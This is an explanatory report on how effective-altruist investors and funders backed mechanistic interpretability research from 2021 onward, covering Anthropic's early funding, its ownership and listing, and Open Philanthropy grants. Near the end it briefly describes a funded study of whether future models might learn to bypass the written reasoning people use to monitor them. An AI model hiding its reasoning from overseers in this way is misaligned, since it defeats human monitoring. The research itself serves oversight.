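# Effective-altruist funding and training in mechanistic interpretability since 2021

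## What are mechanistic interpretability and effective altruism, and what counts as a link between them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the parts and computations inside a neural network, with the aim of explaining what the network does. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down how the finished network translates a sentence or answers a question. Researchers in this field try to work out how it does so, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

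Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where money and careers do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing risks from advanced AI. Since 2021, people and institutions connected with EA have funded a good deal of interpretability research and trained many of the field's new researchers.

### How a network completes a pattern

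Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If the text so far is A B A, where A and B stand for any two tokens, a person would guess that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explained how a transformer can make the same guess with two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

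The first head, in an earlier layer, copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. The second head, called the induction head, is in a later layer and operates at the second A. It gives most weight to the position marked "preceded by A", which is B's position, and raises the probability of B as the next token, which would make the text A B A B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are necessary because B and the second A have no information in common until the first head has acted.

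The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot have memorized. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence and its output makes that token more likely. In ordinary text, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat on the mat" more likely.

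Researchers can test whether induction heads enable a model to learn from its prompt by switching them off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on language models learning artificial sequences from their prompts. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. Olsson and colleagues go much further, suggesting that induction heads may account for most of what models of any size learn from their prompts, though they call their own evidence for large models correlational.

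### Circuits, features and sparse autoencoders

The two heads form a circuit, a group of components inside a network that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit as a part of a graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. The graph has a node for every step of the network's computation and an edge for every flow of information between steps.

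A node can be an attention head or a feature, which is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a concept a person could recognize, such as a curved line or the colour blue. Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to one feature, but often it does not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle. Many researchers have therefore turned to directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

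A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. Write h for the list of activation values at one place in the model. An encoder E turns h into a much longer list z = E(h), with one entry for each candidate feature, and a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. In its standard form, training minimizes the average, over a large body of text, of

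‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Ideally, each activation becomes a combination of a few features, and a researcher can look at the passages where a feature is active and guess what it stands for. The guess can be wrong, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features extracted this way may be illusory or may play no causal part in what the model does.

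### Where the field stood in early 2021

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the work from saliency maps, the dominant method in computer vision at the time, which highlight the pixels that most affect how a network classifies an image.

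In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. They showed that the images that activate these neurons most are curves at the expected angle, that the neurons stop responding as the image rotates, and that setting the weights by hand produces a detector that behaves in much the same way.

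The project was open to outsiders. Distill, the online journal that hosted the thread, asked the collaboration to go through a single vision network of around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. It coordinated the work in a public Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for small projects.

Researchers in natural language processing had been looking inside language models for years by then. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies to 2016 or earlier. The community held its first dedicated workshop in Brussels in November 2018, with the papers collected in *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018). *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) summarizes the methods presented there, which included systematically changing a network's input to see how its performance responds and testing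 whether linguistic information can be decoded from its intermediate layers. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body, gave interpretability its own track at its conference.

When members of the Circuits group moved to Anthropic and turned from image models to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had its own literature and professional community. The two communities worked in parallel for some time, and there was some friction once they met.

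### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that the word "mechanistic" has acquired through that history. Under the narrow technical definition, research is mechanistic only if it identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, as the work on induction heads does. The broad technical definition includes any research that describes a model's internals, even if it doesn't establish causes. The narrow cultural definition includes any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural definition includes all research on AI interpretability, particularly of language models.

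Other authors mostly define the term technically. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also gives a technical definition, but acknowledges that there are cultural reasons for using the term.

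In practice the cultural meaning is hard to exclude. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field. Nanda listed activation patching, a technique that swaps activations between runs of a model to find which ones matter, as mechanistic, but listed a method for editing a model's knowledge that relies on activation patching as non-mechanistic. It is hard to find a technical definition that would separate the two.

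Which meaning one picks matters a great deal for the question of concentration. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into the two communities by the lead authors' networks and background. A paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through the associated alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The alignment community is not the same as effective altruism, but the two share funders and training programs. If someone defines the field by its community and then finds that its members have ties to effective altruism, that finding is partly a result of the definition.

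The share of mechanistic interpretability research that EA funders supported depends on how the field is defined, even when the grants are the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 papers in some year describe the internals of language models, and 40 have lead authors who came in through the alignment community. EA funders supported 30 of those 40 papers and 6 of the other 60. They therefore supported 36 percent of the field under the broad technical definition, which counts all 100 papers, and 75 percent under the narrow cultural definition, which counts only the 40.

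A count can also be too low. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They explain that much of the field's work appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases do not list, and that many researchers doing closely related work do not use the label. A search like this will miss a good part of the research that came out of the alignment community.

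The broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability is the better default here because it does not assume the answer in advance. This report uses that definition except where a source's figures are based on a different one. Its drawback is that it includes work by people who never considered themselves part of the field, which makes any one group's share look smaller.

### Effective altruism and its funders

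Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and people who wanted to compare charities by their results. Much of its money went, and still goes, to global health and animal welfare. A growing part of the movement came to think that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, if systems more capable than people pursued goals that nobody intended. Interpretability appeals to people with this worry because a system that behaves well in tests might behave differently elsewhere, and examining its internals might reveal this before the tests do. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that arguments about existential risk drew many members of the mechanistic community into the field, often from outside machine learning.

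Four funders recur in the field's history. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes mostly small grants, often to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its staff resigned that November when the exchange collapsed.

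### Four tests of a link

Writers often use the label "effective altruist" without defining it. Saphra and Wiegreffe are careful about the word "mechanistic", but a footnote in their paper on the millions that "Effective Altruist charities" have granted for this research lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute without saying why each one counts. The label could mean at least four different things, and one can apply without the others.

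- Money: one of the four funders above, or a donor who publicly identifies with the movement, supplied a substantial part of the organization's funds.
- Governance: people who hold posts in the movement's institutions sit on its board or can appoint those who do.
- Recruitment: a large share of its staff arrived through the movement's student groups, forums, job boards or training programs.
- Self-description: the organization says that it belongs to the movement.

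An organization that meets any one of these tests is EA-linked. That is a low bar, and the label means little unless one also says which test the organization met. Funding shows what a funder wanted to exist, and governance shows who could have steered the organization. Recruitment may do more than either to shape which problems people find interesting, though it is the hardest to measure. An organization's description of itself as EA-linked is about the strongest evidence available, but a denial is weaker evidence because the FTX collapse gave organizations a reason to avoid the name.

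The Long-Term Future Fund is clearly effective-altruist in its governance and self-description, since it belongs to EA Funds, a platform that began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its money also comes largely from donors who chose a fund with that label. There is little need to consider where it recruited its staff when classifying it.

By the rule above, OpenAI counts as EA-linked in 2020, when the first Circuits articles appeared. Open Philanthropy had awarded it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI therefore meets the governance test, at least through one director. The grant was large for a non-profit laboratory in 2017 but small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, so whether OpenAI meets the money test depends on the comparison used. OpenAI hired mostly from the machine-learning profession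 at large and did not call itself an effective-altruist organization. Its EA link does little to explain why Olah's group studied curve detectors.

None of the four tests applies to individuals. A person counts as an effective altruist only if they say they are one, and working at an EA-linked organization or taking a grant from one is not enough. Funders can select for the research they want without asking what applicants believe. For example, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to a call for proposals in technical AI safety, invites work on better ways of finding features. The eligibility criterion for that work is that applicants be clear about which limitation of sparse autoencoders and related methods they plan to address.

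People already apply the same caution to other philanthropies. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Its authors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, and few would infer from the commission that they share the Schmidts' views.

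## Who financed Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, and what did that do for interpretability?

Eric Schmidt was also one of the first investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Most of the other early investors had far closer ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah and four others who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in early 2021. By the spring of 2022 they had announced two funding rounds totaling $704 million.

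### The investors and their ties

Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A funding round on May 28, 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other participants were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Schmidt and investors whom the company did not name. The Series B followed in April 2022 and raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and Anthropic listed Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center as the other participants.

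The four tests of an EA link apply to organizations, so we need to decide which investors' money counts towards Anthropic passing the money test. Bankman-Fried's clearly does, since he publicly called himself an effective altruist. The colleagues who funded the FTX Future Fund with him included Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested personally, not through the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy, but each supplies most of the money behind one of those funders, so their investments should count too.

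The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Polaris Ventures, is a foundation that tries to prevent suffering on a very large scale in the long-term future. Few people outside effective altruism work on that cause, and the foundation drew its staff largely from the movement, so it meets the recruitment test. McClave and Schmidt have no known link to effective altruism.

Neither announcement lists how much each investor paid, but FTX's bankruptcy revealed the largest investment. The American Bankruptcy Institute put FTX's share at $500 million. That is 86 percent of the Series B and 71 percent of the two rounds together, so Anthropic would pass the money test for these years even if all the rest had come from people like Schmidt.

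The date of the purchase is less certain. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Bankman-Fried bought the stake in 2021 through an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay, and ABI gives the same year, so the money may have arrived some months before Anthropic announced the round. Prosecutors at Bankman-Fried's trial argued that FTX had paid for its venture investments with customers' deposits. If so, the movement's contribution to the Series B was mostly the decision by people who believed in the cause to invest other people's money in Anthropic.

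### How much of the company did they own?

An investor who pays an amount I for new shares receives the fraction I/V of the company, where V is the company's valuation after the investment ("post-money"). If a source gives the valuation before the investment ("pre-money"), V is that figure plus I.

Anthropic did not disclose a valuation for its $124 million Series A. Secondary sources give $550 million but disagree on whether that figure is pre-money or post-money. The new investors would have received about 18 percent of the company (124/674) if it is pre-money, or 22.5 percent (124/550) if it is post-money.

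Press reports put Anthropic's valuation in the Series B at about $4 billion. If that figure was post-money, the new investors got 14.5 percent of the company, including 12.5 percent for FTX. (If it was pre-money, the figures are 12.7 and 10.9 percent.) The new shares reduced the Series A investors' stake to 85.5 percent of its earlier size, or between 16 and 19 percent of the company. The backers of both rounds therefore held about a third of Anthropic at most in 2022, and the founders and employees held most of the rest.

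Unchained says Bankman-Fried bought an 8 percent stake. If the $4 billion valuation is right, that figure can't be right for the time of purchase, because paying $500 million for 8 percent implies a company worth $6.25 billion. It is much closer to FTX's later, diluted stake, which ABI put at about 7.8 percent in February 2024, when the Delaware bankruptcy court allowed the estate to sell.

A month later, the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its holding, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. More than half of those shares went to ATIC Third International Investment, a company that Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* connects to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. The trading firm Jane Street bought about $100 million of the shares, and funds managed by Fidelity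 bought $44 million. The price was about $30 a share, which implies a $17 billion valuation for Anthropic. The estate sold the remaining third later in 2024, and the roughly $1.3 billion from both sales went towards repaying FTX's creditors. Within a few months, what had been the largest EA-linked stake in Anthropic passed to owners with no particular interest in the movement.

Later rounds diluted everyone who did not buy more shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the price per share at each round since March 2025, adjusted for the ten-for-one split of September 2026. Dividing each round's valuation by its share price gives a rough count of shares, which can be used to estimate what remained of a 1 percent stake from March 2025. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion, which at $14.10 a share comes to about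 13 billion shares.

| Round | Valuation | Price per share | Implied shares | A 1% stake from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | 11.0 billion | 1.00% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | 13.0 billion | 0.84% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | 14.7 billion | 0.75% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | 16.4 billion | 0.67% |
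| Stock-market listing, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $83.00 | 18.1 billion | 0.61% |

The last row includes employees' options and unvested shares. The shares already outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

FTX's 7.8 percent stake was about 44 million shares. If the 2026 split was the only one since the sale, those would now be about 440 million shares, or 2.4 percent of the company, worth nearly $37 billion at the offer price. At the same rate of dilution, all the Series A investors together would hold between 3 and 4 percent, assuming none had bought or sold shares since. This is a rough estimate, and an error in any of the early valuations would affect it.

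By comparison, Amazon holds about 14.7 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Tallinn and Schmidt are still shareholders, but the size of their stakes is not public, because the prospectus generally leaves out investors with less than 5 percent. The two early rounds together raised $704 million, which is half a percent of the $141 billion that Anthropic raised before the listing, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But they were nearly all the outside money the company had until the end of 2022.

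### What the interpretability team did with its years

Investors who buy shares in a company cannot usually tell it which research to do, so neither round reserved money for interpretability as a project grant would. But the founders did tell investors what to expect. In the Series A announcement, Anthropic named better tools for making large models interpretable as one of its three research priorities, along with reliability and the use of human feedback. It also listed circuit-based interpretability and "multimodal neurons" among its staff's earlier achievements. Multimodal neurons are units in an image-and-text model that respond to one concept in several forms, such as a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and his written name. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI had described them in March 2021, when Anthropic already existed.

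Anthropic had around 40 people when it announced the Series B, and only some of them worked on interpretability. Olah led that work then and still does.

The team's first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, moved the circuits approach from images to text. It starts with transformers so small that one can nearly write out what they compute. A model with no attention layers can use only the current token to predict the next, so its weights approximate a table of which tokens follow which. Each attention head adds one set of weights that determines which earlier positions it attends to, and a separate set that determines what information it moves from them. A model with one attention layer can learn rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues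 found the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues then studied in larger models.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues asked why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. They trained a network to squeeze a list x of n features through a smaller number m of dimensions and rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When features are active most of the time, the network represents the m most important ones and drops the rest. When they are rarely active, it stores more than m of them in directions that overlap slightly. Five features in two dimensions, for instance, arrange themselves as the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes small errors, but these seldom matter because two features are seldom active together. If real networks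 do the same, one needs a method for recovering the overlapping directions.

Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They broke the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the team extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

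By March 2025 the team had connected features into circuits in another commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for capitals to reach Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In July 2026 the team published a paper on the global workspace, an idea from cognitive science that specialized processes share information through a common store.

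Most of the research from 2021 and 2022 needed little computing power. A two-layer transformer costs very little to train, and even the induction-head study used models of at most 13 billion parameters. The early investors' money paid for salaries and gave the researchers a place inside a company that was training its own large models. When the team later needed to examine the internals of a commercial model, it could do so without asking another company's permission, though by then most of the money came from other sources.

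### Would it have happened anyway?

If Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had declined to invest, Olah's group might have stayed at OpenAI, which was already paying for circuits research and had Microsoft's billion dollars to spend. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, both authors in the Circuits thread, did stay, and interpretability work continued there. In 2023 a team including Cammarata used GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, and in 2024 a team including Goh trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 itself. So the research did not depend on Anthropic to survive. But OpenAI published little on the subject in the two years after Olah left, when Anthropic's team worked out its mathematical framework and the theory of superposition. Nobody can say how much of that gap was due to his departure, though it was probably a good deal.

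The other alternative was conventional venture capital, which did back language-model companies led by researchers in those years. Cohere raised $40 million from a group led by Index Ventures in September 2021, and Adept raised $65 million in the spring of 2022. These rounds were much smaller than Anthropic's, and both companies promised products. Amodei said in 2021 that Anthropic expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term. A conventional fund could have accepted that, as Schmidt did, but Anthropic would have faced more pressure to shorten its research phase and found fewer investors willing to invest $500 million.

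Anthropic found investors much more easily after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google put in about $300 million around the turn of the year, and Spark Capital, a conventional venture firm, led the next round in May 2023. These investors did not ask the company to drop interpretability. When Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $3.5 billion Series E, Anthropic (2025) listed deeper research in mechanistic interpretability among the uses of the money. The press release gave no figure for the team's spending, but Anthropic would hardly have mentioned the research while raising money from venture funds if they objected to it.

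Anthropic now also gives a commercial reason for this research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it explains that safety and interpretability research has for-profit value as well as public benefit, so it keeps this work inside the company instead of paying for it from its new charitable fund. At the listing in November 2026, Dario Amodei promised further investment in interpretability, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Both statements come from a company that sells shares and so has a reason to appeal to investors. But if the commercial reason is sincere, it is evidence against the idea that the research needed sympathetic investors for long.

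The best guess is that EA-linked money brought Anthropic's interpretability work forward by about two years. Without it, Anthropic would probably have started smaller or later, or with an investor who wanted a product sooner, and interpretability would have continued at OpenAI with fewer people. During those two years, Anthropic's team wrote the papers that much of the field then took up, so the earlier start may also have influenced what other researchers chose to study.

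### Who controls Anthropic now?

The early investors' shares never gave them a majority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders now holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share and elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks sound for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

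Olah is one of the seven. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he kept 239.5 million shares after the listing, including options and unvested stock, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. Research team leaders rarely share control of the company that pays for their team, and this may protect Olah's team better than any investor's sympathy could.

Anthropic has met the governance test, at least for a time. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on its board until 2024. Its first trustees, named in 2023, included Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures in the United States, the charity that housed the American side of the Centre for Effective Altruism. These positions gave the two men some influence, but there is no sign that either used it to steer the interpretability team, which had its agenda before they arrived.

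### Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism

Anthropic does not describe itself as an effective-altruist organization. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the term, which she found somewhat outdated. The company has kept this distance with investors too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its prospectus by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal company as it can.

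Critics find Anthropic's distance from effective altruism hard to believe, and they can point to personal ties. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Protos lists the two of them and Dario Amodei among those who sold shares to investors in April 2026. Jared Kaplan, another founder, has recalled a drive with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, on which they discussed how to find out which charitable causes do the most good (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story). These ties don't make anyone a member of the movement, but together with the list of early investors, they make it implausible that the company's leaders know effective altruism only from a distance.

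Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, claims that the listing enriched many employees who are openly effective altruists, secretly so, or at least curious about the movement. These categories are so broad that they could include almost anyone. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, an organization central to the movement. That number equals about 1 percent of the present staff, which KSL puts at 5,300. It does not support the view that the company is staffed by the movement today, though it is a minimum for the number of sympathizers, since many effective altruists never take the pledge, and the proportion may well have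 been higher among the 40 people on staff in 2022.

Money is now starting to flow from Anthropic's shareholders to philanthropy. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic describes the promises in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half the staff have joined a scheme under which Anthropic matches the shares they give to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged $23 billion so far, before any matching. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed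 a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

The founders have not said who will receive their gifts or when, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Shares in donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later, may take even longer to reach a charity because these funds have no annual payout requirement. Anthropic has also committed 5 percent of its shares to a separate Public Benefit Fund, and has mentioned using it for large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Neither use has much to do with effective altruism as such. Still, some observers quoted by the Associated Press expect the movement's charities to gain the most from employees' giving, and a few of those charities have begun to court the donors.

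## What did Open Philanthropy and similar funders pay for in interpretability?

Dustin Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares as an investor. Separately, he and Cari Tuna donated to interpretability through grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly funded. Some of these grants went to university labs for interpretability alone. The largest went to organizations that also did other work, so the total depends a good deal on what one counts.

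### The grants, 2021 to 2026

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, received the most and worked on interpretability among other things. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with research mentors in AI safety, and ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp that teaches them the engineering. Open Philanthropy often paid for these two programs through other organizations, such as the charity AI Safety Support and the London company Conjecture.

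The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants that went wholly or partly to interpretability. Most amounts come from grant pages published by Open Philanthropy, such as *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, or by the foundation Good Ventures, such as *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*. Others come from Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' records, on pages such as *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Dates marked "c." are approximate. The fourth column shows whether a grant counts toward both the low and high estimates below or only the high one.

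| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Redwood Research, general support (four grants) | $9,420,000 | High (two-thirds) | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2022 | Alignment projects with deep learning, 24 listed recipients | $16,604,737 | Both (one quarter) | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | Redwood Research, general support for 18 months | $10,700,000 | High (two-thirds) | Open Philanthropy |
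| November 2022 | Northeastern University, David Bau's lab | $562,128 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| c. late 2022 | MATS, third cohort | $1,538,000 | High | Longterm Wiki |
| c. 2022–23 | Neel Nanda, independent research | $70,000 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| c. 2022–23 | FAR AI, research with Alex Tamkin | $50,000 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | FAR AI, a more interpretable architecture | $100,000 | Both | Longterm Wiki |
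| c. 2023 | MATS in London | $457,380 | High | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | ARENA | $223,569 | High | Open Philanthropy |
| c. 2023 | Leap Labs, interpretability research | $230,000 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| c. 2023 | EleutherAI, Nora Belrose's team, four years | $2,642,273 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2023 | Northeastern, postdoctoral post for Sam Marks | $116,072 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
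| November 2023 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | $732,631 | High | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | Harvard, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | $1,000,000 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | Northeastern, Bau's lab, two years | $1,095,017 | Both | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | MATS, sixth and seventh programs | $2,381,609 | High | Good Ventures |
| June 2024 | MATS, the same two programs | $3,382,029 | High | Good Ventures |
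| July 2024 | ARENA | $318,272 | High | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2024 | Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 | Both | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | MATS, program extension | $709,567 | High | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | MATS, research expenses | $660,000 | High | Good Ventures |
| March 2025 | MATS, project extensions | $2,321,550 | High | Good Ventures |
| March 2025 | Sincxpress, an online course | $30,000 | Both | Good Ventures |
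| April 2025 | Stanford, Christopher Potts | $743,500 | Both | Longterm Wiki |
| 2025 | ARENA | £817,200 (about $1,000,000) | High | Open Philanthropy |
| By 2025 | Timaeus, operating expenses | $1,557,000 | High | Open Philanthropy |
| c. 2025 | UC Berkeley, Emma Pierson | $499,597 | High | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2026 | University of Maryland, Sarah Wiegreffe | $270,000 | High | University of Maryland |

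### Why a simple total misleads

Four of the small grants, for Marks's post, Geiger's group, Leap Labs and Sincxpress, total $1,113,072. Redwood received 18 times as much, $20.12 million, in general support, which it could spend however it thought best. In 2023 critics estimated that about a third of Redwood's funding went to Constellation, an office it ran for several AI safety groups. The rest paid for all of its research, only part of which was interpretability.

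The April 2022 awards are also awkward because they paid for projects on several subjects, and Open Philanthropy published one total for all of them. That total has since grown, though the award date has stayed the same. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first gave it as $14,459,002. It was $15,700,072 by March 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, and has been $16,604,737 since May 2025, according to Good Ventures' page of the same title.

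None of these versions breaks down the total by project. The latest version adds one recipient, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, and its total is $904,665 higher than the previous one. If nothing else changed, that was the size of his grant. The latest version lists six of its 24 recipients under interpretability: Belinkov, Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. If all 24 recipients received equal amounts, these six received about $4.15 million in total.

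The low estimate is $11.5 million. It counts only money that Open Philanthropy described as for interpretability research or teaching, plus that quarter of the April 2022 awards.

The high estimate, $41 million, adds every other grant in the table that may have paid for some interpretability. It counts these grants in full, leaving out only the third of Redwood's support that went to Constellation. A few are borderline. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and a network's design shape what the network learns. Pierson had used sparse autoencoders to find patterns in text, such as which features of a Yelp review predict its star rating, and her grant funds work to extend that method to the behaviour of frontier models. Wiegreffe, co-author of *Mechanistic?*, will test whether future models might learn to skip the written reasoning that people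 now use to check them, according to the University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026).

The high estimate certainly overcounts interpretability funding in one respect, because MATS also trains people in other kinds of alignment research and in governance. If we guess that half of Redwood's research money and a third of the training money went to interpretability, the total would be about $25 million. The table omits Open Philanthropy's support for MATS in April 2022 and June 2023 and for ARENA in November 2023. It may also omit other grants, because Open Philanthropy does not publish all of them.

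The choice of rule also changes who appears to have benefited. About two-thirds of the low estimate, which counts only grants with "interpretability" in the title, went to universities. About two-thirds of the high estimate, which also counts general support and training, went to Redwood, MATS and ARENA, which recruited heavily from effective altruism or the AI safety community around it. The funding therefore supported academic science in a fairly ordinary way and also built up institutions in the funder's own community.

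### Who wrote the 2021 call

The April 2022 awards came from an open call that Open Philanthropy published in autumn 2021. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* allowed anyone in academia or industry, or working alone, to ask for up to $1 million over up to two years. Interpretability was one of the call's four subjects.

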